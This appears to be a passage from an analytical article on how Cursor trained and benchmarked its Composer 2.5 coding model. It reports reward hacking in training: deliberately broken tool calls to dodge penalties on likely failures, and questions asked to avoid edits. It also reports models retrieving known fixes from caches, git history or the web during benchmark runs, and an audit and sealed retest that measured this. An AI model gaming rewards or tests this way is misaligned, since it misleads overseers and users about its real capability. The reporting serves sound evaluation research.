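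Cursor has not said how often Composer 2.5 took such shortcuts or what it did about them. It gave more detail about two earlier cases from training Composer on real users' reactions. At first, Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The model also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and Cursor changed the reward to stop the decline in editing.

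Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a much fuller defense against cheating on similar tasks. The team removed compiled files and caches that could reveal a solution, including caches outside the codebase, and restricted network access. A dedicated agent then tried to cheat in each environment and found many ways to do so that the team had not seen in training. The team repeated the cleaning and testing until the agent could no longer find a way to cheat, and continued to audit rollouts during training.

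When the reviewers confirmed a hack, its reward was set to zero before the trainer calculated the advantages. Suppose one of the four successful attempts in the library example had used the cache. Its advantage would fall from 0.75 to −0.19, while that of the other three would rise to 0.81. This correction makes the model less likely to repeat the behavior, whereas cleaning up the environment only removes an opportunity for it. Cursor's textual hints could also discourage the behavior, since the search for a leftover file happens at an identifiable point in the rollout, but Cursor has not said it used them this way.

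It is also unknown whether the released model still takes these shortcuts. Composer 2.5 did look up known fixes during some benchmark runs, but that alone does not prove it learned to do so from deletion tasks. Researchers could test this directly by leaving caches and compiled copies in new deletion tasks and counting how often the released model uses them, with and without an instruction not to.

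## Training for effort and communication style

A coding agent that passes every test can still be tiresome to work with if it takes ten minutes over a one-line change, edits files when the developer only had a question, or finishes with a report so long that the developer can't tell what it changed. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* points out that most coding benchmarks measure only whether the code works, while developers also care about readability, waiting time, cost and how the agent behaves during a session.

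Cursor's editor also offers rival models, so an annoyed developer can easily switch to one of them. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* profiles Nate Schmidt, a Cursor engineer whose work includes studying what makes developers "quietly switch away" from a model mid-task. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company also runs controlled experiments on live traffic, because some output looks correct to a grader but feels worse to the person using it.

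Before Composer 2, Cursor had already trained Composer 1.5 to think very little on easy problems and to keep thinking on hard ones until it found a satisfying answer. Cursor has published the formula behind such training only for Composer 2.

### The length penalty

During Composer 2's reinforcement learning, Cursor subtracted a penalty from the reward that depended on how much work the rollout contained:

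C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

Here x is the amount of work, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Cursor computes x as a weighted combination of six quantities: the tokens the model spends on thinking, the tokens in its tool calls, the tokens the tools return, the tokens in its final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. It has not published the weights or its values for k and q.

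With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the formula becomes 2(√(1 + x) − 1). Going from 0 to 3 units of work then costs 2, while going from 99 to 102 costs only about 0.30. In general, the cost of a little more work is

C′(x) = (1 + kx)^(−q)

which starts at 1 and falls as x grows. Cursor's reason for this shape is that a developer notices every extra step on a task that needs only a few tool calls, but hardly notices one more step among hundreds.

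Suppose a correct solution receives a reward of 1 and Cursor multiplies C by 0.01 before subtracting it. Three extra units at the start of a task lower the reward by 0.02, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than 2 percentage points. After 99 units, three more are worthwhile if they raise the chance by 0.3 points. Training therefore discourages rechecking a trivial edit but allows another test run late in a difficult repair.

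The penalty for a single step is small, but the total for a long session may not be. With q = 0.5, doubling the work from 3 to 6 units adds 1.3 to the penalty, and doubling it from 100 to 200 adds 8.3. As q approaches 1, the penalty becomes log(1 + kx)/k, and doubling a long session adds about the same amount whatever its length. Above 1, the penalty can't exceed 1/[k(q − 1)], so extending a very long session adds almost nothing. How strongly the penalty discourages long work on hard tasks therefore depends heavily on q, which Cursor has not disclosed.

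A length penalty can also train a model to stop early on hard tasks. If every attempt at a task fails, the attempts differ mainly in length, so the shortest one receives the highest reward. In the example, an attempt that stops after 24 units has a penalty of 8 and one that stops after 99 has a penalty of 18, which leaves the shorter attempt's reward 0.10 higher. Cursor has not said whether it applied the penalty to failed attempts. Composer 2's success rate rose throughout reinforcement learning, so any such effect was too weak to stop the improvement.

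Cursor says the penalty taught the model to make several tool calls in parallel. An agent that needs three files can request them one at a time, over three turns, or all at once. Requesting them together takes two fewer turns, which lowers x and shortens the developer's wait, although the number of calls and the text they return stay the same. Elapsed time isn't part of x, so a test suite that runs for ten minutes adds no more to the penalty than one that runs for ten seconds and prints the same output.

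### Rewards for style and conduct

Cursor also rewarded Composer 2 for its coding style and communication, and penalized it for using its tools poorly. For example, Cursor's agent can write itself a to-do list, which the user can follow, and the model lost reward if it created items and left them unfinished.

Cursor also watched for new habits during training and occasionally added a reward to correct one. At times the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, which would clutter a codebase that people have to maintain. It also stopped using any tool except the terminal at times, which meant giving up tools such as Cursor's semantic search.

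The length penalty may have encouraged both habits, although Cursor does not give a cause. Reasoning inside a comment counts as tool-call text rather than thinking, so moving it there would lower x if thinking tokens were weighted more heavily. A single terminal command can search, read and change several files, which saves calls and turns.

Tests can't measure whether an explanation is clear or a function is readable. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Dzhulgakov said the usual solution is to have a language model judge the output against written criteria. Developers often use a separate judge for each criterion, because one judge with many criteria can be less reliable. He said the method works because judging an answer is easier than producing it. He was speaking of the field in general, and Cursor has not confirmed that it scores style this way.

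Such criteria can also go wrong. Jackson and colleagues mention models that split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score. The researchers preferred to learn from real users' reactions, and tried this on Composer 1.5 by updating the model every few hours and comparing versions on live traffic. Agent edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and latency fell by 10.3 percent. The first two changes are small, but they come from people doing their own work, so they are better evidence than a judge's score of what the model is like to use.

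Live training also gave the model a habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits, which shows how hard it is to get the amount of editing right. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the original reward never made asking another question a worse choice than making a risky edit. Cursor's account of Composer 2.5 does not mention training on live users.

### Cursor's private tests of behavior

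To measure these qualities, the Composer 2 team built five sets of tests to supplement CursorBench's main score. For each set, they chose situations that bring out a particular behavior and wrote a rubric for grading the response.

The intent test uses ambiguous requests. The instruction-following test checks whether the model follows its general instructions, the user's messages, and "rules" and "skills", which are stored guidelines for a project or a kind of task. The eager-editing test consists of questions that call for an answer and no change to the code. For example, if a developer asks why a function tries three times before giving up, an agent that changes the number to five fails, even if five is a better number.

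The code-quality test covers both code and comments, so it should detect the habit of leaving reasoning in comments. In the interruption test, the user stops the agent partway through a rollout or gives it feedback. The agent then has to take in the new information without losing the useful part of its earlier work. Ordinary benchmarks rarely include this situation, because they set a task and grade the result.

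Intent and eager editing conflict, and a model can do well on one by taking it too far. An agent that always asks first would never make a needless edit, but it would annoy a developer whose request was clear. Cursor has not published scores on any of the five tests for Composer 2 or Composer 2.5, so outsiders cannot tell how well the rewards worked or which behaviors improved between the two versions.

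### What Composer 2.5 added

For Composer 2.5, Cursor added its textual hints to the rewards for style and communication. For example, if a report was confusing, the hint might be to state the cause of a bug before listing the changes.

Cursor also lists effort calibration among the improvements but does not explain how it achieved them. Its post on Composer 2.5 doesn't mention the length penalty. The penalty was probably still in use, since *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor followed the Composer 2 recipe, but Cursor may have changed the penalty's shape or weight. The harder synthetic tasks could also have taught the model when long work is worthwhile.

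The post supports this point mainly with a chart of "effort curves". Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Composer 2.5* (2026), a review on a training company's blog, describes the chart as plotting CursorBench scores against average cost per task. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each appear as a curve because Cursor tested them at several of the effort settings available to users. Composer 2.5 is a single point, with a high score and a low cost. The caption in The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* describes the same comparison.

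In this chart, "effort" is a setting that applies to every task. The curves show how much a rival's average score rises when its user pays for more work, but not whether Composer 2.5 works longer on hard tasks than on easy ones.

A single point also cannot show how much Composer 2.5 would gain from more work. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, considers a score at one level of spending sufficient for most purposes if scores reliably level off early, but less useful if they keep rising. Opus 4.7's CursorBench score was still rising at its highest setting. Composer 2.5's score might also rise if the model had a higher setting, or it might already have reached its limit.

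Composer 2.5 has no effort setting, so it matters more that the model calibrates its effort well. A developer who finds GPT-5.5 careless can raise its effort, but a Composer 2.5 user has to rely on the model's judgment or ask it in the prompt to try harder.

### Tokens and steps per task

Cursor's July 2026 results for CursorBench 3.1 include the average number of tokens and steps per task. The last column below is the average number of tokens divided by the average number of steps.

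| Model and effort setting | Tokens per task | Steps per task | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 15,152 | 37 | 410 |
| Composer 2 | 14,163 | 40 | 354 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 9,446 | 30 | 315 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 9,065 | 35 | 259 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 13,329 | 40 | 333 |
| Opus 4.7, low | 13,164 | 29 | 454 |
| Opus 4.7, extra high | 43,942 | 72 | 610 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum | 62,989 | 96 | 656 |

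Composer 2.5 wrote 7 percent more tokens than Composer 2 and took about 7 percent fewer steps, while its score rose by 11 points. Its total effort hardly changed, so nearly all the improvement came from using that effort better. This could reflect better calibration, but a more capable model with the same habits would produce the same figures.

Composer 2.5 wrote 60 percent more tokens per task than Kimi K2.5, the model it started from. Cursor's training taught the model to work longer, and the length penalty presumably limited the increase.

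At its maximum effort setting, Opus 4.7 used 4.2 times as many tokens as Composer 2.5. At extra high, its default in Cursor's comparison, it used 2.9 times as many. At low effort, it used slightly fewer tokens than Composer 2.5 but scored 15 points lower.

At medium effort, its default, GPT-5.5 used 40 percent fewer tokens and two fewer steps than Composer 2.5, but scored 4 points lower. At high effort, it came within a point of Composer 2.5's score and used 12 percent fewer tokens, but took three more steps. Cursor promises on its product page top-level quality with "fewer steps, tokens, and cost per task". The table supports this against Opus 4.7, but the claim about tokens does not hold against GPT-5.5.

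Token counts from different companies are only roughly comparable, because each model splits text into tokens differently. Cursor's figures also appear to leave out most of the text the model reads. Even at the Fast version's output price, 15,152 tokens would cost 23 cents, less than half the average cost per task in the same table. The rest must come from input, since the harness resends the growing context to the model at every step.

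Counts that include this input are far larger. Amplifying, a website that compiles data on coding tools, lists 1.4 million tokens per task for Composer 2.5 in a June 2026 snapshot of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Those tests used different tasks, but that is unlikely to explain a ninetyfold difference. Cursor's figure is therefore a reasonable measure of the model's output but not of all the tokens it processes.

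Developers notice waiting time more than token use. *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports an average of 6.7 minutes per task for Fast and 9.3 for Standard. Fast was the third-quickest agent in the comparison, behind Opus 4.7 at medium effort in Anthropic's Claude Code (5.8 minutes) and GPT-5.5 at medium effort in Cursor's command-line tool (6.2 minutes). Fast and Standard are the same model, so the difference in their times comes from how Cursor runs it, not from training.

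### Whether effort follows difficulty

These figures are all averages, so they show how economical an agent is overall but not whether it puts more effort into harder tasks. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are easy and half are hard. One agent writes 15,000 tokens on every task, a second writes 5,000 on the easy tasks and 25,000 on the hard ones, and a third does the reverse. All three average 15,000 tokens, but only the second adjusts its effort sensibly.

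Cursor says on its product page that Composer 2.5 "pushes harder on long-running problems" and answers simpler requests quickly. Cursor could support this by publishing how many tokens and steps Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 use on each task, grouped by difficulty. Difficulty would have to be measured independently of both models, for example by the time an engineer needs or the share of other models that succeed. Otherwise a task could count as hard just because Composer spent a long time on it.

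The success rate in each group also matters, because an agent that gives up on hard tasks uses fewer tokens too. A stronger test would make the model keep working past the point where it normally stops. If the extra work often turned failures into successes on hard tasks but rarely changed the result on easy ones, the model would be stopping too soon on the hard tasks.

Two later versions of CursorBench offer a rough substitute. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) preserves Cursor's results for version 3.2, from July, and version 4.0, from September. Composer 2.5 scored 56.1 percent on version 3.2 and 27.7 percent on version 4.0, where other models also scored much lower. It used 21 percent more tokens on version 4.0, up from 14,286 to 17,347, and took 41 steps, up from 33.

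Composer 2.5 used more tokens on the harder benchmark, but this is unremarkable because models on a fixed effort setting did too. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 at low effort, which used about as many tokens as Composer 2.5 on the easier benchmark, used 46 percent more on the harder one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort used 17 percent more. The comparison is loose because Cursor may have changed the grading or the harness between benchmark versions, and stricter grading would lower scores without requiring more work. It also compares whole benchmarks, while calibration concerns individual tasks.

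Cursor asked users about communication and effort in a forum thread, *Share your Thoughts on Composer 2.5!* One early tester preferred the new model's tone to that of Composer 2, which had seemed "very dry and sometimes antagonistic", but called its adaptive thinking "very hit-or-miss". The model gave three generic, simplistic answers to a complex engineering and coding request before giving a thorough one on the fourth try. Between tries, the user had only added phrases such as "please think harder".

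That is clearly too little effort on a hard request, and an overly strong length penalty could cause it. But this is one person's experience from the first few minutes of use, and random token sampling could explain part of the difference between attempts.

Another user in the thread praised how Composer 2.5 analyzes a problem before editing and verifies its changes afterwards, but reported that it made beginner mistakes. For example, it readily wrote code that queries a database once per item in a list when a single query would do. Such code usually passes its tests and becomes slow only when the list grows, so a reward based on tests would rarely penalize it.

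## Benchmark scores against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5

Cursor launched Composer 2.5 with scores on its own CursorBench and two public benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and compared it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Composer 2.5 scored within two points of Opus 4.7 on all three benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored 13 points higher than Composer 2.5 on Terminal-Bench and slightly lower on SWE-bench Multilingual. On CursorBench, the ranking of the three models depends on the effort settings chosen for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

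### How Cursor builds and grades CursorBench

CursorBench tasks come from the daily work of Cursor's engineers. The Cursor Blame tool traces committed code back to the agent request that produced it. According to Jain, this gives Cursor a real request paired with a reference solution. Many tasks come from the company's private codebase, and Cursor refreshes the set every few months.

CursorBench tasks have much shorter descriptions than those in public benchmarks and require much larger code changes. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives a median description length of 390 characters for the version of CursorBench used for Composer 2, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. The median change is 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual. Cursor has not published these figures for the version it used at Composer 2.5's launch.

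The retry-loop bug described earlier is one of the tasks. In another, an engineer reports that some chat responses repeat everything written so far each time a few characters arrive, and asks how many of 954 saved responses have this fault. The agent must write a program to detect the fault and tune it until it finds the exact number of cases without counting normal responses. A variant of the bug starts differently, so an agent that works only from the engineer's example will miss some cases. Anthropic also describes an even shorter request, which is just an error trace and the word "fix", and one that tests whether the agent objects when the user blames the wrong module.

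A vague request can have many good solutions, and a fixed set of tests might reject some of them. Cursor therefore uses "agentic graders", presumably language models that inspect the result with tools. It has not published their instructions or error rate. For Composer 2, Cursor ran every agent on the tasks several times in a copy of its production system and averaged the results. The published score measures only whether the solutions are correct.

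### Why Cursor prefers it to public benchmarks

Cursor found that public benchmark scores often correlate only loosely with how useful a model is to developers. SWE-bench and its variants consist mainly of isolated bug fixes, while Terminal-Bench includes puzzles such as finding the best chess move. The tasks are also described in detail, so the agent does not have to work out what the user wants, which is often a large part of the job.

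Models may also have seen the answers in training. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public repositories, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce reference solutions from memory. Jain adds that nearly 60 percent of the unsolved problems had flawed tests. Digital Applied's *CursorBench v3.1* (2026), an analysis on an agency's blog, puts the figure at 59.4 percent of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed.

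Public benchmarks can also make very different models look alike. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3 percent and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5 scored 74.9. Jain reports that CursorBench separates such models better and that its rankings agree more closely with Cursor's experiments on live users. The agreement with live use is the best argument for the benchmark, since developers want a score that predicts how well a model will work for them. But the live results are private too, so outsiders can't check it.

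### Objections to a private benchmark

Cursor writes the CursorBench tasks, runs the agents and grades the answers. Nobody outside the company can inspect the tasks or repeat the test. Cursor hasn't published the number of tasks, which is missing from Jain's post, the Composer 2 report and the public leaderboard. According to Digital Applied, the benchmark-tracking site BenchLM displays the CursorBench results but leaves them out of its rankings because Cursor is judging its own model.

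*When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) describes CursorBench as an internal quality-control tool that Cursor has also used in marketing. A quality-control benchmark should resemble the work Composer is trained to do, but that resemblance gives Composer an advantage when it is compared with rivals. Cursor also tracked CursorBench performance during Composer 2's reinforcement learning. Even without training on the tasks, a team that keeps checking one benchmark will tend to keep the changes that raise the score. Anthropic and OpenAI had no comparable access to the tasks.

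Keeping the tasks private doesn't fully prevent leaks either. The Composer 2 report said that CursorBench completely avoids contamination from training data. But in July 2026, Cursor disclosed that Grok 4.5's training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase, which gave that model an advantage of unknown size. Cursor did not give the same warning about Composer 2.5, which appears in the same table.

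The benchmark may also leave out some of the hardest tasks. Cursor finds tasks with Cursor Blame, which starts from code that engineers committed, so a request on which every agent failed may never be included. This probably makes the benchmark easier than the engineers' work as a whole, but it does not clearly favor Composer.

In Cursor's favor, it published results in which its own model did not come first. Cursor also sells access to competing models, and Anthropic calls it "an unusually neutral judge" for that reason, though in an article about the record score of Anthropic's own model on CursorBench. The objections mean that outsiders need other tests to confirm the scores, though none shows that the scores are wrong.

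### The launch scores and who produced them

Cursor's product page gives the scores from the launch chart.

| Benchmark | Composer 2.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.1 | 63.2% | 64.8% at maximum effort; 61.6% at extra high (default) | 64.3% at extra high; 59.2% at medium (default) | 52.2% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% | 73.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% | 61.7% |

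Cursor ran all the models on CursorBench. On the two public benchmarks, it ran only the Composer models and used the scores Anthropic and OpenAI had reported for theirs. *Cursor Composer undercuts competition*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, objected that this mixes scores from different harnesses and that nobody had yet reproduced the comparison in a single harness.

The comparison does mix developers' own scores with scores from Cursor's harness, but this probably hurts Composer more than it helps. For the Composer 2 report, Cursor ran several outside models in its own harness and listed the results beside the developers' scores. The developer's score was higher in eight of the nine cases where Cursor gave both. On SWE-bench Multilingual, for example, Opus 4.6 scored 75.8 percent in Cursor's harness and 77.8 percent according to Anthropic.

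The gap between Cursor's scores and OpenAI's own was larger for OpenAI's models on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 64.8 percent in Cursor's harness and 77.3 percent in OpenAI's report, partly because Cursor counted three tasks blocked by OpenAI's safety filters as failures. Differences in setup could therefore explain much of GPT-5.5's 13-point lead over Composer 2.5, though the lead still matters to developers who can use GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own software.

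How much Cursor's training seems to have added also depends on the harness. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's harness, 14.7 points below Composer 2.5. Moonshot AI reported 73.0 percent for the same model, which reduces the gap to 6.8 points. Jain says that tasks from some benchmarks, including SWE-bench Multilingual, end up in training data, so memorized fixes may have raised the scores of all these models.

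### How the effort setting changes who leads

Composer 2.5 comes third on CursorBench in the launch chart when its rivals are at their highest settings, 1.6 points behind Opus 4.7 and 1.1 behind GPT-5.5. It comes first when all three models are at their defaults, 1.6 points ahead of Opus 4.7 and 4.0 ahead of GPT-5.5. Digital Applied ranks it second, using a BenchLM list that gives Opus 4.7's score at maximum effort but GPT-5.5's at medium.

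The default comparison shows what developers get if they leave the settings alone. The comparison at the highest settings better shows how much the models can do if the user is willing to wait and pay. Composer 2.5 has only one setting, so its score is the same in both. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists each effort level separately because each makes a different tradeoff between score, cost and speed.

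Most of these gaps are also small enough to be noise. Cursor warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful, but without the number of tasks nobody outside the company can calculate how small is too small. A rough formula shows what depends on it. If one model succeeds where the other fails on a fifth of N tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about

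√(0.2 / N)

This gives an error of 4.5 percentage points for 100 tasks, 2.2 for 400 and 1.4 for 1,000. Repeated runs would reduce the error somewhat. The gaps of 1.1 and 1.6 points would be hard to distinguish from chance at any of these sizes. The 4-point lead over GPT-5.5 at medium effort would be fairly convincing with 1,000 tasks and doubtful with 400. Only the 11-point improvement over Composer 2 would be clear even with 100. The launch results are good evidence that Composer 2.5 improved on Composer 2 and roughly matches the two rivals on this kind of task, but they do not show which of the three is best.

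### Why Composer 2 has two scores

Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent on CursorBench in its own technical report but only 52.2 percent in the chart for Composer 2.5. Cursor had changed the benchmark in between. The report used CursorBench-3, which Cursor's change log lists as version 3.0. Its tasks were edits, refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and bug fixes. Version 3.1 added problems on understanding a codebase, finding bugs, planning and reviewing code. Cursor also improved the grading criteria for some editing tasks.

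Composer 2.5 scored 63.2, which is 11 points higher than its predecessor on the same version of the benchmark. The predecessor's old score of 61.3 came from a different version, so it isn't directly comparable.

Kimi K2.5's score fell less than Composer 2's between versions, from 36.0 to 31.9 percent, so Composer 2's lead over its base model shrank from 25.3 to 20.3 points. Part of that lead may have been specific to editing code, although the new grading criteria could also explain some of the change. Composer 2.5 leads Kimi K2.5 by 31.3 points on version 3.1, so its advantage holds up on the wider mix of tasks.

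### An outside test in May 2026

Artificial Analysis published the first major outside comparison on May 20, two days after the launch. Its Coding Agent Index was a simple average of three benchmarks. Composer 2.5 scored 62, up from 48 for Composer 2. Opus 4.7 scored 66 at maximum effort in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 65 at extra-high effort in Codex.

| Component | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
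|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA (difficult software repairs) | 12% | 47% |
| Terminal-Bench v2 (command-line tasks) | 64% | 66% |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about a codebase) | 69% | 72% |
| Index | 48 | 62 |

Nearly all of the 14-point gain comes from the first component, which rose by 35 points while the other two rose by 2 and 3. Composer 2.5's score of 47 percent was comparable to that of Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. The first component's results warrant the most caution, because SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from public repositories and Composer 2.5 looked up known fixes in some benchmark runs.

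Cursor reported a 7.6-point rise on Terminal-Bench, from 61.7 percent for Composer 2 to 69.3 percent for Composer 2.5. Artificial Analysis measured a rise of 2 points, scoring Composer 2 higher and Composer 2.5 lower than Cursor did. Differences in setup or chance could explain the discrepancy, but the outside test gives little support to a large improvement on command-line tasks.

Each of these models ran in its own developer's software, or harness, so the index measures the model and harness together. Programmers face a similar choice, but the index can't show how much of a score is due to the model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 outperformed both rivals when all three ran in Cursor's harness. However, Cursor trained Composer to use that harness. At least one rival, GPT-5.5, also ran there at medium effort, so the result doesn't show that Composer would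 beat both models at full effort.

Amplifying's copy of the results from June 9 lists a score of 62.9 for Composer 2.5, based on 358 tasks with three runs each. The Batch reports 63 for Composer 2.5 and 67 for Opus 4.7. If two agents differ on a fifth of the tasks, as assumed before, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 2.4 points. The rivals' leads of 3 and 4 points are therefore more likely real than not, but not conclusive. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the components of the index, so the scores now in its *Coding Agent Benchmarks* are not comparable with those from May.

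### Where Composer 2.5 stands now

Newer models soon passed Composer 2.5 on CursorBench. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 72.9 percent on version 3.1, nearly 10 points above Composer 2.5. Cursor's Nate Schmidt said the score was so high that his team suspected cheating. The team read the model's work on the hardest tasks and concluded that it had solved them legitimately.

Cursor meanwhile kept making the benchmark harder. In the tables below, each model can take up several positions, one for each effort setting.

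| Version and date of table | What Cursor changed | Composer 2.5 | Position | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, July 2 | Added codebase understanding, bug finding, planning and review | 63.2% | 9th of 36 | Fable 5, 72.9% |
| 3.2, July 28 | Added instruction following and advanced tool use | 56.1% | 34th of 53 | Fable 5, 70.5% |
| 4.0, November 8 | Added long tasks, including refactoring, investigations and managing jobs | 27.7% | 73rd of 81 | Opus 5.5, 57.8% |
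| 4.1, December 1 | Revised instruction-following problems and raised the time limit | Not listed | None | Gemini 4 Neon, 65.4% |

GPT-5.5, the only original rival that can still be compared on version 3.2, scored 58.4 percent at extra-high effort and 53.8 at medium. Composer 2.5 trailed the higher setting by 2.3 points, up from 1.1, and led the lower one by 2.3, down from 4.0. It may be slightly weaker than GPT-5.5 on the added problems, but changes this small could also be noise.

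The fall on version 4.0 is better evidence about long tasks, which Cursor presents as a strength of Composer 2.5. Other models also lost a great deal, but Composer 2.5 lost somewhat more than models that had scored about the same on version 3.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at high effort went from 1.9 points below Composer 2.5 on version 3.2 to 3.0 points above it on version 4.0, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 at high effort widened its lead from 0.8 to 3.1 points. This is mild evidence that Composer 2.5's training on long tasks carried over to the new problems less well than its rivals' training did.

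Cursor's November 8 table, the most recent to include Composer 2.5, covers 19 models. At their best settings, the other 18 all scored higher than Composer 2.5. The eight entries below Composer 2.5 are all rival models running at medium effort or lower.

Cursor left Composer 2.5 out of the December table for version 4.1. Scores for entries in both the 4.0 and 4.1 tables changed by less than five points, so Composer 2.5 would probably still rank near the bottom.

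## How scores change when published answers are out of reach

SWE-bench and its variants draw their tasks from bugs that open-source developers had already fixed. For each task, the agent receives a description of the problem and the project as it was before the repair, and tests show whether the agent's change works. The developers' repair is still public, so an agent that finds it can pass without solving the problem itself, even if the model never saw the repair in training.

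An agent with internet access can look up the pull request (the page where a developer proposed the repair and others reviewed it) or open the current version of the file. Without internet access, it may still find the repair on its own disk. Most developers track changes with Git, which keeps a project's past versions in a hidden folder. Some benchmark setups included this folder in full and reset only the visible files to the older version, so the folder still contained the later repair.

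The nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) documented agents using both routes on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult repairs. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub in its own copy of the benchmark, and warns that stronger models may find other ways around the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes similar precautions. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the testing firm Scale AI also caught models looking up answers online for benchmarks that don't involve bug fixes. Performance fell by about 15 percent when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosted many of the benchmarks.

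### Cursor's audit of Opus 4.8

Cursor built an agent to check how often this happens in its own tests. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, reports the agent's findings on 731 SWE-bench Pro rollouts by Claude Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, at maximum effort. This was presumably one rollout per task, since the benchmark's public set has 731 tasks. The agent received the problem statement and the complete rollout, but not the test result, and judged whether the model had retrieved the known fix.

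The auditing agent concluded that in 63 percent of the successful rollouts, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Across all rollouts, Opus 4.8 found the accepted pull request or the repaired file online in 57 percent and copied the fix almost word for word. In 9 percent, it took the fix from the project's history. Jain gives no error rate for the auditing agent, but this kind of copying should be fairly easy to recognize because a rollout records what the model opened.

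One task came from a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, but the version of jq installed in its environment already included the fix. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and looked for the solution. In another case, an agent found a copy of the benchmark online that included the hidden tests and the reference solution. Composer 2.5 also used such shortcuts. In Cursor's example, it found the later fix in the project's history and applied it.

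A model that looks up a fix might also have been able to write one. Opus 4.8 solved 87.1 percent of the tasks with the usual access, and retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of that score (0.63 × 87.1). When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell by only 14.1 points. If Opus 4.8 still solved every task it had solved without help, it also worked out about three quarters of the fixes it had previously looked up.

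### The sealed retest

For the retest, Cursor removed each project's history before the agent started and restored it only for grading. It also blocked network access except to a list of package registries, so the agent could still install the software a project needed.

| Benchmark and model | Standard | Sealed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | | | |
| Opus 4.8, maximum | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
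| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | | | |
| Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7, maximum | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5 fell 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, the largest drop in the study. It lost more than a quarter of its score, while Opus 4.8 lost about a sixth. Chance can't explain the drop, because with 731 tasks it would typically shift such a difference by about 2 points. Jain writes that Cursor does not consider the standard SWE-bench Pro score reliable for Composer, because it mixes coding ability with access to known fixes.

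On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5's score fell less, but its position changed more. It trailed Opus 4.7 at maximum effort by 5.7 points before sealing and by 8.9 after. It led GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort by 1.4 points before sealing and trailed it by 2.8 after. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Cursor tested, Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth to last. The lowest sealed scores are close together, so another run might move it up a place or two.

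These results also weaken a comparison in the launch chart, which put Composer 2.5 only 0.7 points behind Opus 4.7 on this benchmark. The chart used Anthropic's figure of 80.5 percent, although Opus 4.7 reached 84.80 percent at maximum effort in Cursor's standard harness. For most of the models Cursor had tested earlier, the developer's own figure was higher than Cursor's, but here it was lower, which favored Composer. Anthropic's figure is almost identical to Opus 4.7's sealed score of 80.47 percent. Anthropic may also have restricted access to the answers, in which case the chart compared an open score for Composer with a sealed one for Opus. But the harnesses differed, so the match may be a coincidence.

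The study also found larger drops for newer Claude models. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark. OpenAI's models generally lost less than Anthropic's recent ones, and their drops did not grow in the same way from one version to the next.

The numbers are more credible because Cursor had little to gain from reporting that its own model's score fell the most. Cursor did stand to gain from the wider argument, since Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code and names CursorBench, where Composer 2.5 compares much better with its rivals.

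### How much of the drop comes from lost answers

The sealed harness blocked ordinary help as well as known fixes. Without the web, an agent cannot read a library's documentation or look up an error message, as an engineer repairing a bug might. Jain calls the drop in scores a proxy for the combined effect of closing the leaks, and notes that broad access can be a legitimate part of some tests. Cursor trained Composer with a web search tool, so some of its drop could come from losing that ordinary help.

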